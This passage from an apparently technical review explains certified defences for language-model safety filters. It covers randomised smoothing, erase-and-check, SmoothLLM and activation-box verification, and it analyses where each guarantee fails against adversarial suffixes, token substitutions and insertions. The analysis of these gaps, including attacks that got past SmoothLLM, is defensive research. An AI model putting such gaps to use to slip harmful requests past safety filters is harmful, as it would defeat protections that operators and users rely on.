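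Combining several attacks can also inflate measured success by chance. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises counting a test case as broken if any of the attacks breaks it, which is right for a deterministic classifier. But suppose ten attacks each produce a version of a text that passes a random filter 10% of the time. If each version is run once, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes and the text is counted as broken, even though no version passes more than 10% of the time. A fairer method is to use one set of fresh draws to choose the best attack for each text and a second set to measure its success rate.

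Re-scoring can remove false successes but cannot recover a successful attack that the search discarded after an unlucky draw. Testers can miss fewer of these by also re-scoring the candidates that came close. If many of those succeed on fresh draws, the search needs more draws per candidate.

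## How does randomised smoothing certify a filter?

Randomised smoothing uses the filter's own noise to prove a limit on how much a small change to a text could lower its smoothed score. The certified radius is the largest number of changed tokens for which the proof guarantees that the score stays at or above the threshold, τ.

### Overlapping copies

Suppose a filter masks each token with probability 0.25, and an attacker changes the last word of "How do I pick a lock" to "wine". The filter masks that word in a quarter of draws. In those draws, both texts produce the same masked copies, such as "How do I pick a ___", with the same probabilities. The model inside the filter receives only the masked copy, so these draws contribute the same amount to both smoothed scores.

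In the other 75% of draws the changed word is visible, and the proof assumes that the change lowers the score as much as possible. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the smoothed score can fall by at most 0.75. If it was 0.95 before the change, it is at least 0.20 afterwards.

The argument does not depend on how the model works. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains, for models that take images and text as input, that a small change to an input can completely alter a single output but cannot greatly alter the distribution of the input's noisy copies.

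### The Gaussian result for images

The text certificates developed from a result for images. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) studied a classifier that adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel and returns the class that the underlying model predicts most often. They measured an attack by its length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

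Their proof considers every possible model that gives the right answer with probability p_A on noisy copies of the original image. It then finds the one that does worst on noisy copies of the attacked image. This worst model divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to the attack. After an attack of length d, it gives the right answer with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With two classes, the right answer keeps its majority as long as d is below

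R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A)

For σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64 when p_A = 0.9 and still 0.13 when p_A = 0.6. On ImageNet, the method certified correct answers for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, which allows one pixel to change by half its range.

Earlier researchers had proved smaller radii for the same kind of classifier. Cohen and colleagues showed that their radius is the largest that p_A alone can justify, because any attack beyond it would fool some model with the same p_A. Real networks can be more robust than this worst case. When the researchers attacked certified ImageNet images, they succeeded on 17% within 1.5 times the certified radius and 53% within twice the radius, although a better attack might have succeeded more often.

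### The worst filter as a knapsack problem

The same question can be answered for text, even though text has no flat boundaries. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) gives a general method that also covers discrete data. Chen and colleagues present it as a fractional knapsack problem, where the task is to fill a bag to a fixed weight with the lowest total value, and the bag may include a fraction of an item.

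Here, every possible noisy copy z is an item. Its weight is p(z | x), the probability that the original text x produces it. Its cost is p(z | x′), the probability that the altered text x′ produces it. The worst filter must match the real filter's score on the original text, so the copies it flags have a total weight of p_A. Their total cost is the worst filter's score on the altered text, and the worst filter is the one that makes this score as low as possible.

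The solution is to sort the copies by the ratio p(z | x′)/p(z | x) and flag them from the lowest ratio upwards until their total weight under p(z | x) reaches p_A. The last copy may need a score between 0 and 1 for the total to equal p_A. No other choice gives the altered text a lower score, because if a filter flagged a high-ratio copy and left a low-ratio one unflagged, shifting some of the flagged weight from the first to the second would reduce that score without changing p_A.

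Suppose, for example, that the vocabulary has five tokens, and the noise keeps each token with probability 0.6 or replaces it with one of the other four, each with probability 0.1. The attacker changes one token. Every other position has the same noise distribution in the original and altered texts, so only the changed position affects the calculation.

| Token at the changed position in the copy | Probability from the original text | Probability from the altered text | Ratio |
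|---|---|---|---|
| The original token | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1/6 |
| One of the three unrelated tokens | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| The attacker's token | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 |

If p_A = 0.8, the worst filter flags all the copies in the top row and two-thirds of those in the middle row. These flagged copies have weights of 0.6 and 0.2 for the original text, but 0.1 and 0.2 for the altered text, so the filter's score falls from 0.8 to 0.3. Every filter with this noise and this p_A therefore scores at least 0.3 after one change.

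The worst filter fits everything the proof assumes about the real one, so nobody can derive a better bound from p_A alone. A stronger certificate needs more information about the model. Chen and colleagues suggest adding the filter's scores on several related texts, but sorting may no longer solve the resulting problem. If the filter returns only 0 or 1, the worst filter can't give any copy a partial score. Including this restriction can raise the bound slightly, but the exact calculation is impractical for realistic texts. All the certificates Chen and colleagues report use the fractional version, which allows partial scores.

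### The masking bound

Masking makes the sorting very simple. Suppose the filter masks each token with probability β and the attacker changes d tokens. The possible copies fall into three groups:

- **At least one of the original d tokens is visible.** Only the original text can produce these copies, and it does so with probability 1 − β^d.
- **All d positions are masked.** Both texts produce these copies with the same total probability, β^d.
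- **At least one of the attacker's tokens is visible.** Only the altered text can produce these copies.

The worst filter starts by flagging copies that show an original token, since they add nothing to its score on the altered text. They can account for at most 1 − β^d of p_A. Anything left over has to come from copies that both texts produce, so

g(x′) ≥ p_A − (1 − β^d)

If the right-hand side is negative, the bound is simply zero and the certificate is empty.

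The table applies the formula to β = 0.25 and p_A = 0.95.

| Changed tokens | Chance that all are masked | Lowest possible score | Certified at τ = 4.6×10⁻⁵ | Certified at τ = 0.1 | Certified at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.0125 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | 0.0156 | 0 | No | No | No |

The same filter on the same text therefore has a certified radius of 2, 1 or 0, depending on the threshold.

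A simple keyword filter can produce the worst case. At β = 0.25, a filter that flags any copy showing at least one of two keywords has a smoothed score of 0.9375 on a text that contains both. If an attacker replaces both keywords, the score falls to zero. A certificate for two changes at this β therefore needs p_A to be above 0.9375, because otherwise the real filter might work like this one.

Better accuracy can increase the radius only up to a limit set by β and τ. Even if p_A = 1, the bound is β^d, so a radius of d can be certified only if β^d is at least τ. With β = 0.25 and τ = 4.6×10⁻⁵, the radius can't exceed 7, because 0.25⁷ is 6.1×10⁻⁵ and 0.25⁸ is 1.5×10⁻⁵. With the same β, the largest possible radius is 1 at τ = 0.1 and 0 at τ = 0.5.

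Masking can need a much higher p_A than Gaussian noise to give any guarantee. In the image example, p_A = 0.6 was enough for a radius above zero at a threshold of 0.5. With masking at β = 0.1, even p_A = 0.9 guarantees nothing after one changed token. This is because a slight change to an image leaves most of its noisy copies about as likely as before, whereas two texts that differ in one token produce the same masked copy only when that token is hidden in both.

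### Random substitution

The uniform-substitution kernel replaces tokens instead of masking them. It keeps each token with probability 1 − β and otherwise replaces it with a different token chosen uniformly from the vocabulary. With V tokens in the vocabulary, each possible replacement has probability α = β/(V − 1). The five-token example used this kernel with β = 0.4.

With more than one changed token, the copies can be sorted in groups. Among the d changed positions, let i be the number where the copy differs from the original text and j the number where it differs from the altered text. Every copy with the same i and j has the same ratio:

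p(z | x′)/p(z | x) = (α/(1 − β))^(j−i)

A computer therefore has to sort at most (d + 1)² groups instead of every possible text. This limit does not depend on the length of the message, which d tokens the attacker changes, or what replaces them.

For the same p_A and β, random substitution gives a certificate at least as strong as masking if β is at most 1 − 1/V. Chen and colleagues prove this by converting masked copies into randomly substituted ones, filling each gap with a random token and occasionally replacing a visible token. The conversion doesn't use the original text, so it can't make copies of the two texts easier to tell apart. In the five-token example, masking would guarantee a score of 0.2 after one change, instead of the 0.3 that random substitution guarantees.

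The advantage nearly disappears with a realistic vocabulary, because the noise rarely picks the attacker's token. With 50,257 tokens, β = 0.25 and p_A = 0.95, the bounds for one and two changes still round to 0.20 and 0.0125. Chen and colleagues found a case in which substitution had a radius of 2 and masking a radius of 1, but p_A in that case was 0.93754, almost exactly at the boundary.

The remaining theoretical difference is that, under random substitution, every text can produce every possible copy of the same length. If the smoothed score is exactly 1, the model must give every copy a score of 1, so no substitution can lower the smoothed score. In practice, no finite number of draws can establish that the smoothed score is exactly 1.

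### Replacing p_A with a lower bound

The operator has only a sample estimate of p_A for these formulas, and an estimate that is even slightly too high could lead to a false certificate. Underestimating p_A is safe because lowering it never increases the guaranteed score, so Cohen and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both replace p_A with a lower confidence bound.

Chen and colleagues calculate a one-sided 99% Clopper–Pearson lower bound on p_A from a million draws per text. The bound has at most a 1% chance of being above the true p_A. Suppose the filter masks with β = 0.25 and flags 950 of 1,000 copies. The lower bound is about 0.93, which is too low to certify two changes, so the radius is 1. If the filter flags 9,500 of 10,000 copies, the lower bound is about 0.945 and the radius is 2.

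The 99% confidence applies to one text at a time. Over 50 texts with independent draws, there is up to a 40% chance that at least one lower bound is too high. A bound that is too high doesn't necessarily make that text's certificate false, because the true p_A might still be high enough for the same radius.

### Certificates for language-model filters

Chen and colleagues built filters by instructing four general-purpose language models to label a request as safe or unsafe. They added noise with β = 0.1 to the 50 AdvBench requests from their attack test, then used another model to repair each noisy copy before the filter read it. The repair step does not affect the proof, because f can include any step after the noise is added. The table shows the mean certified radius in tokens at τ = 4.6×10⁻⁵.

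| Filter model | Masking | Random substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

Masking did better for both Llama models, even though substitution has the stronger bound at the same p_A. This is likely because a mask, unlike a random token, marks exactly where the repair model needs to fix the text. The repaired text is then closer to the original, which raises p_A.

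The radius depended heavily on which model did the repairs. The main experiments used a diffusion language model, which is trained to restore corrupted text. When GPT-4o did the repairs for the Llama-3 filter instead, the mean radius rose from 1.82 to 2.76 with masking but fell from 1.54 to 1.42 with substitution. When Vicuna or Llama-3 did the repairs, they followed the instructions so poorly that the radius was zero.

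More noise did not help either. With the Llama-3 filter and masking, the mean radius fell from 1.82 at β = 0.1 to 1.44 at β = 0.25 and 0.94 at β = 0.5. The extra overlap between the texts increased the radius less than the drop in p_A reduced it, since a short request often depends on one or two words that the noise may hide.

### The suffix setting

Chen and colleagues' larger figure, a mean radius of 6.41 tokens for Llama-3-8B with random substitution, comes from a more restricted test. They added 20 copies of a padding string to the end of each request and applied noise with β = 0.25 to everything after the first ten tokens. The certificate covers substitutions in that noisy region, not changes to the first ten tokens. It also doesn't guarantee that the verdict would stay the same if an attacker appended any six tokens.

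Masking gave a mean radius of 6.57 in this test, close to the cap of 7. The smoothed scores must therefore have been almost 1 for most requests. AdvBench requests are short, so the protected tokens probably contained most of the harmful meaning, and the noise had little effect on the verdict.

A large radius can also be misleading in this setting. With masking, the mean radius rose to 12.35 at β = 0.5 and became infinite at β = 1, where the filter hides everything after the first ten tokens. Nothing an attacker writes after those tokens can affect the verdict, but neither can an honest user's words, even if they make the request harmless.

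### The threshold and false alarms

All these radii depend on a threshold of 4.6×10⁻⁵. The next table shows how the mean radius changes at higher thresholds. It covers 150 request-filter pairs, from 50 requests and three of the models, with β = 0.1.

| Threshold τ | Masking | Random substitution |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6×10⁻⁵ | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 0.0001 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| 0.001 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
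| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For masking, the zeros follow from the formula. At β = 0.1 and τ = 0.1, a certificate for one change would need p_A to be exactly 1, and at τ = 0.5 no value of p_A would be enough. A noisier filter could certify one change at τ = 0.1, as in the earlier example, where β = 0.25 and p_A = 0.95 give a radius of 1. The published results for high thresholds cover only β = 0.1, so they do not show how many requests would reach this radius.

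Chen and colleagues chose the low threshold using harmless prompts from MT-Bench, a set of questions for testing chatbots. They made 100,000 noisy copies of each prompt. If the filter flags none of them, the 99% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the prompt's smoothed score is

1 − 0.01^(1/100,000) ≈ 4.6×10⁻⁵

At this value of τ, the filter flags a text if more than about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies triggers the underlying model. A harmless text that triggers the model on one copy in 1,000 would look almost perfectly safe by ordinary standards, but its smoothed score would be more than 20 times the threshold, so the filter would flag it.

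The calibration therefore gives only limited evidence about false alarms. Chen and colleagues used the same prompts to choose the threshold and to check it, and they do not claim a zero false-alarm rate for harmless text in general. They also told the models to label unclear requests as safe, which reduces false alarms but may cause the filter to miss more harmful requests. The MT-Bench prompts are also probably easy cases. If noisy copies of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones were flagged at rates close to those Li and colleagues found for their judges, this threshold would be unusable.

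The low threshold also weakens the guarantee, because the certificate covers the smoothed score and not single draws. If an altered text had the minimum score of 4.6×10⁻⁵, an operator who scored 100 noisy copies would have less than a 0.5% chance of seeing any flags.

### When a few words change the meaning

A very large radius would be undesirable even if it were possible, because the certificate covers every substitution within the radius, including those that make a request harmless. If a filter flags "How do I pick a lock" and has a certificate for one changed token, it must also flag "How do I pick a wine".

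Chen and colleagues derive a limit on the useful radius. Let K be the smallest number of tokens whose information someone must remove to make a request harmless. For example, if they must remove both the word for a harmful action and the word for its target, K = 2. An ideal judge would change its verdict after K suitable changes, so its radius can be at most K − 1.

The researchers estimated K themselves for each of the 50 AdvBench requests. It averaged 2.12 tokens, only slightly above GPT-4o's certified radius of 2.02. By this estimate, the certificates for short requests are already close to the largest useful radius. The comparison is rough because the researchers made only one set of labels and did not check whether others would agree.

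The limit applies to an ideal judge, and a real filter can exceed it by flagging requests that are no longer harmful. This may explain the radius of 2.76 with GPT-4o as the repair model. GPT-4o can reconstruct a harmful request from the surrounding words even when the important words are missing, and the filter then flags the reconstruction. The same behaviour can cause false alarms. If someone asks "How do I pick a wine", the masked copy is "How do I pick a ___", and the repair model fills in "lock", the filter may flag a harmless request.

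Masking also limits the certified radius of any filter that follows the meaning closely. If a text has K important tokens, the noise hides all of them with probability β^K, and such a filter should not flag the text that remains. Its smoothed score on the original text is therefore at most 1 − β^K. At that maximum, the masking bound for K changes is zero, so the certified radius must be less than K.

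For longer texts, the noise limits the radius more than the meaning does. Chen and colleagues repeated each request several times in one prompt, so that an attacker would have to change every copy. The table shows the results for the Llama-3 filter at β = 0.25 and τ = 4.6×10⁻⁵.

| Times the request appears | Certified radius, masking | Certified radius, random substitution | Estimated limit from meaning |
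|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 1.06 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 4.20 | 3.26 | 5.24 |
| 3 | 5.90 | 5.34 | 8.36 |
| 5 | 6.84 | 6.62 | 14.60 |

When a request is repeated five times, the radius for masking is close to its cap of 7, while the limit from meaning is more than twice as high. But repeating a request is an artificial way to make a prompt long, and ordinary long prompts may behave differently.

One possible improvement is to treat important and unimportant words differently. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) separates the tokens that carry a prompt's meaning from those that give it structure, then shows the classifier only k of the N meaning-bearing tokens at a time. If an attacker changes R of those N tokens, the chance that none of the changed ones appears is

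C(N − R, k) / C(N, k)

With N = 20, k = 5 and R = 2, this is 55%. Showing the classifier fewer tokens increases the overlap between the original and altered texts but gives it less text to classify. The formula counts only changes to meaning-bearing tokens, so a complete guarantee must also cover changes to other tokens and edits that alter which tokens fall into each group.

*CluCERT* (2025) instead replaces randomly chosen words with others of similar meaning, which should do less damage to the text than inserting random tokens. But the overlap argument works only if the original and altered texts can produce some of the same copies, so noise limited to similar words gives little or no protection when an attacker substitutes an unrelated word.

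### Insertions and deletions

The certificates that Chen and colleagues calculate apply only to texts of the same length, compared one position at a time, so they do not cover insertions or deletions. If an attacker adds a word to the start of a request, every later token shifts by one place, and that single insertion can count as a change at almost every position.

Padding, as in the suffix test, gives an attacker places to substitute new tokens but does not solve this problem. Chen and colleagues suggest that a certificate for insertions and deletions may need noise that also adds and removes tokens, so that texts of different lengths can produce the same copies. Their certificates also don't cover long human-written prompts, which usually change far more tokens than any of these radii allow.

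## Which other certificates cover a filter's verdict?

The smoothing certificates described so far cover replaced tokens but not added ones, and many attacks work by adding text to a harmful request. Other proposed guarantees cover additions or need no noise, but each depends on its own assumption about the attacker or the filter.

### Erasing an added suffix

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proposed a procedure called erase-and-check. In its simplest form, it protects against attacks that append at most d tokens to a request. It runs the filter on the text as received, then on the text without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d. It flags the text if the filter flags any of these versions.

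If the attacker added 12 tokens and d is at least 12, one of the versions is the original request, so the procedure flags the attacked text whenever the filter would have flagged the original. The guarantee holds regardless of how the attacker chose the tokens or how the filter works, even if the filter is randomised. If the filter flags the original on 92% of draws, erase-and-check flags the attacked text at least 92% of the time.

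The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's detection rate on unattacked requests. Kumar and colleagues measured a rate of 92% with Llama 2 as the filter, using 520 requests from AdvBench. A small classifier that they trained for the task flagged all 120 harmful requests in its test set, so its detection rate is at least 97% with 95% confidence. The training and test requests came from the same benchmark, so the rate could be lower on other kinds of request.

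This guarantee increases false alarms because each extra version gives the filter another chance to flag a harmless text. If each version had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, checking 21 versions would give a 19% chance of at least one. Errors on similar versions tend to coincide, so the real increase is usually smaller. The Llama 2 filter still passed over 94% of harmless prompts with d as high as 30, but those prompts averaged only about 15 tokens, so most had far fewer than 30 shortened versions to check. The trained classifier passed 98%, partly because it was trained on shortened harmless prompts.

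Some false alarms follow from the guarantee. If the filter flags "How do I pick a lock", erase-and-check must also flag "How do I pick a lock in this video game", because erasing the last four words leaves the first question.

Flagging a text when any one version is judged harmful certifies much longer suffixes than a majority vote does. Kumar and colleagues proved that a vote over the same versions can certify a suffix of at most d/2 tokens, because a longer suffix leaves some of its tokens in most versions. However, the guarantee covers only harmful texts, so an attacker may still be able to make a harmless text look harmful. Kumar and colleagues consider this unimportant because users do not want their own prompts blocked, but it could matter if an attacker controls a document that someone else's prompt includes.

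The procedure also works for tokens added elsewhere, but the number of versions a filter would have to check grows quickly. The table shows this number for a received text of 35 tokens with d = 20.

| Where the attacker can add tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 511 |
| At any positions | About 29 billion |

Kumar and colleagues tested additions of up to three tokens, scattered at any positions. The guarantee doesn't hold if the attacker replaces or deletes any of the request's original tokens, because erasing tokens can't restore the original request.

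### Checking only some of the versions

RandEC, a variant from the same researchers that needs less computation, checks the received text and a random sample of the shortened versions. With d = 20 and a 20% sample, it checks 4 of the 20 shortened versions. In their test, the trained classifier alone missed every attacked request with a 20-token suffix, while RandEC caught more than 90% of attacked requests.

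RandEC has no certificate because its sample may not include the version that restores the original request. A 20% sample includes that version one time in five, so the original argument proves only a 20% detection rate for a request that the filter always flags.

The measured rate was much higher, probably because most suffixes stopped working when RandEC erased only part of them. But the attack had optimised its suffixes against the classifier alone. A search for suffixes that still work after partial erasure might bring detection much closer to 20%. The researchers' other fast variant, GradEC, uses the classifier's gradients to choose which tokens to erase, and it has no certificate either.

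### Assuming that attacks are fragile

SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and has the model answer all of them. A majority vote then decides whether the responses count as harmful. SmoothLLM's 2023 guarantee assumes that an attack suffix stops working once any k or more of its characters change.

Under this assumption, the guarantee depends only on how often the random changes land in the suffix. Suppose a prompt has 240 characters, of which the last 100 are the suffix, and SmoothLLM changes 24 characters in each copy. Then 97.8% of copies have at least six changes in the suffix. If k = 6, the attack fails in those copies.

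The assumption did not hold when *Towards Realistic Guarantees* tested it in November 2025 on Llama 2 and Vicuna, two models with 7 billion parameters. Attack success fell gradually as more characters changed, and it levelled off above zero. For one set of attacks on Llama 2, the success rate after i changes was roughly

0.292 × e^(−0.376i) + 0.013

The revised guarantee therefore allows some attacks to survive. It assumes that a copy with at least k changed suffix characters still produces a harmful response with probability at most ε. If X is the number of suffix characters that change, the probability that the attack fails on one copy is at least

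α = (1 − ε) × P(X ≥ k)

The formula above gives a success rate of about 4.4% after six changes, so the paper's worked example uses k = 6 and ε = 0.05. With these values, α is 92.9%. A majority vote over three copies would stop the attack at least 98.6% of the time, which already meets the example's target of 95%. The paper suggests ten copies, for which the calculation gives 99.998%.

The difficulty is knowing ε. A tester who already has the suffix can simply make many altered copies of it, count how many still work, and calculate a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on ε. The paper instead estimates ε from the average success of many known attacks, although its proof needs a value that holds for the particular suffix in use.

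An average survival rate can hide the suffixes that matter most. Suppose 95 of 100 known suffixes always fail after six changes and the other five always survive. The average survival rate is 5%, so a tester who relied on it would set ε to 0.05 and expect ten copies to stop almost every attack. But the five surviving suffixes would get through every time, however many copies the tester used.

An attacker who knows about SmoothLLM would look for exactly these suffixes. An estimate from known attacks is useful for a new attack only if the new attack comes from the same kind of process, and nobody can guarantee that in advance. According to the paper, users must refit its formula for each model and attack, and natural-sounding prompts survived character changes better than strings from a gradient search.

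The paper's result depends heavily on which fitted formula is used. A second formula for Llama 2 falls to 5% only after 28 changes, but SmoothLLM makes 24 in the worked example, so no certificate would be possible at ε = 0.05. (The paper is inconsistent about which formula describes scattered changes and which describes changes to a block of neighbouring characters.) The white-box search by Chen and colleagues also got 32% of requests past SmoothLLM on Llama 2. Their settings and measure of success were different, but the result is a reason to treat the revised guarantee as a forecast for familiar attacks.

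### Voting on partly hidden prompts

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (February 2026) describes Certified Semantic Smoothing, which makes no assumption about how fragile an attack is. The method shows the classifier many copies of a prompt, each with some of its meaning-bearing tokens hidden, and decides the verdict by majority vote. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) had already defined a smoothed model that returns the most common answer over randomly masked prompts.

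Ordinary language models often misread texts with missing tokens, so the 2026 researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 on partly hidden prompts to make its votes agree more often. When the model saw 70% of the tokens, a gradient-based attack succeeded 1.2% of the time, compared with 84.2% without a defence.

The paper's certificate is statistical, although the paper calls it "a deterministic certificate of safety". It would be deterministic only if the vote covered every possible set of hidden tokens. The researchers instead sampled 100,000 votes per prompt and calculated a Clopper–Pearson bound with 99.9% confidence. A deterministic certificate is possible for short texts. If the model sees 14 of 20 tokens, there are only 38,760 ways to choose the hidden tokens, fewer than the researchers sampled, but the number rises to 5.6 billion if it sees 28 of 40.

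A more serious problem lies in the theorem. Let ρ be the probability that every changed token is hidden. By the same argument as the masking bound, the correct verdict's share of the votes can fall from p_A by at most 1 − ρ, so it keeps its majority if

p_A − (1 − ρ) > 1/2

The paper's proof derives an equivalent condition, but its theorem states a weaker one. With two possible verdicts, the theorem requires only p_A > 1 − ρ.

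A simple keyword filter shows why this is not enough. Suppose the model sees 70% of the tokens and flags every copy in which the keyword is visible, plus one-sixth of the copies in which it is hidden, so p_A is 75%. For one changed token, ρ is 0.3, and the stated condition is met because 75% is more than 70%. But if the attacker replaces the keyword, the filter flags only 5% of copies and the verdict changes.

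The table compares the largest radius each condition could allow with the median radius the paper reports. The first limit assumes that p_A is exactly 1, and the second assumes that all 100,000 votes agree.

| Share of tokens the model sees | Limit from the proof | Limit from the stated condition | Reported median radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 90 | 28 |
| 30% | 1 | 26 | 21 |
| 50% | 0 | 13 | 15 |
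| 70% | 0 | 7 | 8 |

The proof supports none of the radii in the table. At 50% and 70%, the radii are larger than even the faulty condition allows. The paper recommends the 70% setting and elsewhere gives it an average radius of 14.6, but a majority vote at that setting cannot certify robustness to even one changed token. A much lower threshold could do so, as in the masking certificates of Chen and colleagues, but it might cause more false alarms.

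Like the masking certificates, this one does not cover insertions and deletions, although the paper's description of the attacker includes them. The measured drop in attack success does not depend on the theorem and may still be real. It is less clear how well the model handles ordinary questions, because the paper gives its accuracy at the 70% setting as 94.1% in one table and 67.9% in another.

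### Adding noise to tokens and numbers

Some filters take images as well as text, and an attacker may change both. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) derived a certificate for this case. Their filter replaces random tokens in the text and adds Gaussian noise to the image, then averages its verdicts over many noisy text-image pairs.

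Delattre and colleagues apply the likelihood-ratio argument to the text and image together, because separate certificates would not cover changes to both at once. Suppose the smoothed score is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5. If the worst text change and the worst image change could each lower the score by 0.3, either one alone would leave it at 0.6, above the threshold. Together they might lower it to 0.3. The Gaussian noise makes the calculation easier because it replaces the abrupt steps of a text-only certificate with a smooth curve.

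They tested LLaVA-Guard, a safety classifier for text and images, on 400 memes whose text and image were each harmless alone but harmful together. The filter used 10,000 draws per meme and the same low threshold as Chen and colleagues, 4.6×10⁻⁵. The table gives the average certificates. The joint image radius also allows for one added token.

| What the attacker changes | Separate certificate | Joint certificate |
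|---|---|---|
| Image (length of the change) | 3.99 | 3.76 |
| Text, by adding a suffix | 3.26 tokens | 3.07 tokens |
| Text, by changing tokens anywhere | 1.02 tokens | 0.33 tokens |

Covering both kinds of change weakens the guarantee slightly when the attacker can only add a suffix, but nearly eliminates it when the attacker can change the text anywhere. Delattre and colleagues say this is because changing one or two words in a meme often makes it harmless.

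The averages in the first two rows cover only the 100 memes for which at least one method could certify something. If the other 300 count as zero, the average joint certificate for a suffix falls to about 0.8 tokens. The researchers also attacked 20 certified examples and found no violations. This is weak evidence, because a violation would require the filter to pass more than 99.995% of noisy copies, and the attack estimated that share from only 1,000 draws.

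*Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* combines the two kinds of noise within the text. The method shows the model a random subset of tokens and adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings (lists of numbers) that represent them. Its certificate depends on how many tokens the attacker changes and how far those tokens' embeddings move. To cover an added suffix, the method first pads the prompt to a fixed length, so the attacker's tokens replace padding.

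Measuring the distance between embeddings distinguishes small changes from large ones, which a simple token count cannot do. But an attacker can type any token, however far its embedding is from the padding's. A certificate that covers every possible suffix must therefore allow for the furthest tokens, and the finer measurement may then add little.

### Drawing a region around known harmful prompts

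Formal verification can avoid sampling altogether. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, examined only the last step of a guard classifier. By that stage, the model has turned the whole prompt into a list of numbers, h, called its activations. The last step multiplies these by fixed weights, w, adds a constant, b, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

z = w·h + b, score = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

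The researchers collected the activations of known harmful prompts and drew a box around them, with a lower limit l_i and an upper limit u_i for each number. The lowest value of z anywhere in the box is

z_min = Σ min(w_i l_i, w_i u_i) + b

If the score at z_min is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. This proof is exact and takes very little computing.

For example, suppose there are two activations with weights 2 and −1, and b = 0. If the first ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 1, z_min is 1 and the lowest score is 0.73. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags every point in the box. But if one more harmful prompt has a first activation of 0, the box must stretch to include it. Then z_min is −1 and the lowest score is 0.27, so the box can no longer be certified.

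Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and built boxes from 10,000 toxic texts. None of the classifiers could be certified with either one box or several smaller ones. Some of the toxic texts inside the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, below every threshold tested, so the failures were not just a result of drawing the boxes too generously. But running the classifiers on those texts would have revealed the same errors.

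Even a certified box would protect only the prompts that fall inside it. The researchers built boxes from 9,900 of the toxic texts and tested how many of the other 100 fell inside. For the Llama classifier, a single box contained only 23% of the new texts, and several smaller boxes contained at most 28%. GPT-2's single box contained 83%, but also many harmless texts. The new texts came from the same dataset and had not been altered to evade the classifier, so coverage of deliberate attacks could be even lower.

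The researchers also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the activations and calculated how much of each distribution the classifier would flag. The table compares these figures with the share of 100 toxic texts that each classifier actually flagged at the same threshold.

| Classifier | Share of the fitted distribution flagged | Share of toxic texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 55% | 86% |
| GPT-2 | 90% | 85% |
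| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 100% |

The large gaps for BERT and Llama suggest that the fitted distributions do not describe real toxic texts well, although the 100 texts may also have been easier than the rest. Lowering BERT's threshold raised the first figure to 100%, but the classifier then flagged 59 of 100 harmless texts.

Both methods leave out the part of the model that turns text into activations, so neither proof limits how far the activations can move when an attacker changes the text. A randomised filter would add another difficulty, because each draw produces different activations and the region would have to contain nearly all of them.

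## What can sampled outputs certify?

The certificates described so far concern a filter's verdict on a text. A sampled-output certificate instead limits how often a whole system, the main model plus any filters around it, produces harmful or forbidden responses. These certificates provide two different kinds of guarantee. For the first, a tester samples responses and calculates a statistical upper bound on the share that are harmful. This bound applies only to the prompts, or the mix of prompts, that the tester sampled from. The second comes from a rule for generating responses and holds for every prompt, but it limits the probability of each individual response rather than the total probability of harmful responses.

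### Counting clean samples

Suppose a tester sends the same prompt many times, keeps the responses that pass the output filter, and checks n of them for harm. Let p be the true probability that a response is harmful, given that it passed. If the samples are independent, the chance that none of them is harmful is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p with 99% confidence, the tester needs this chance to be at most 1%, which gives

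n ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1%, the right-hand side is 458.2, so the tester needs 459 clean samples. If the true rate were 1% or higher, a run of 459 clean samples would happen less than 1% of the time.

| Harmful rate to rule out | Clean samples needed at 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 44 |
| 1% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 46,050 |

This is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound for zero failures. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the Clopper–Pearson interval to a model's responses to one fixed prompt. This interval also includes a lower bound, so it allows only a 0.5% chance of error on each side, and 459 clean samples give an upper bound of 1.15% instead of 1%.

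A single harmful response among the 459 raises the one-sided bound to 1.44%. A tester who decides beforehand to tolerate one failure needs 662 samples to get the bound below 1%. The tester can't claim 99% confidence after starting with 459 samples, seeing one failure and then extending the test to 662, because a system with a true rate of 1% would pass this two-stage test 1.6% of the time.

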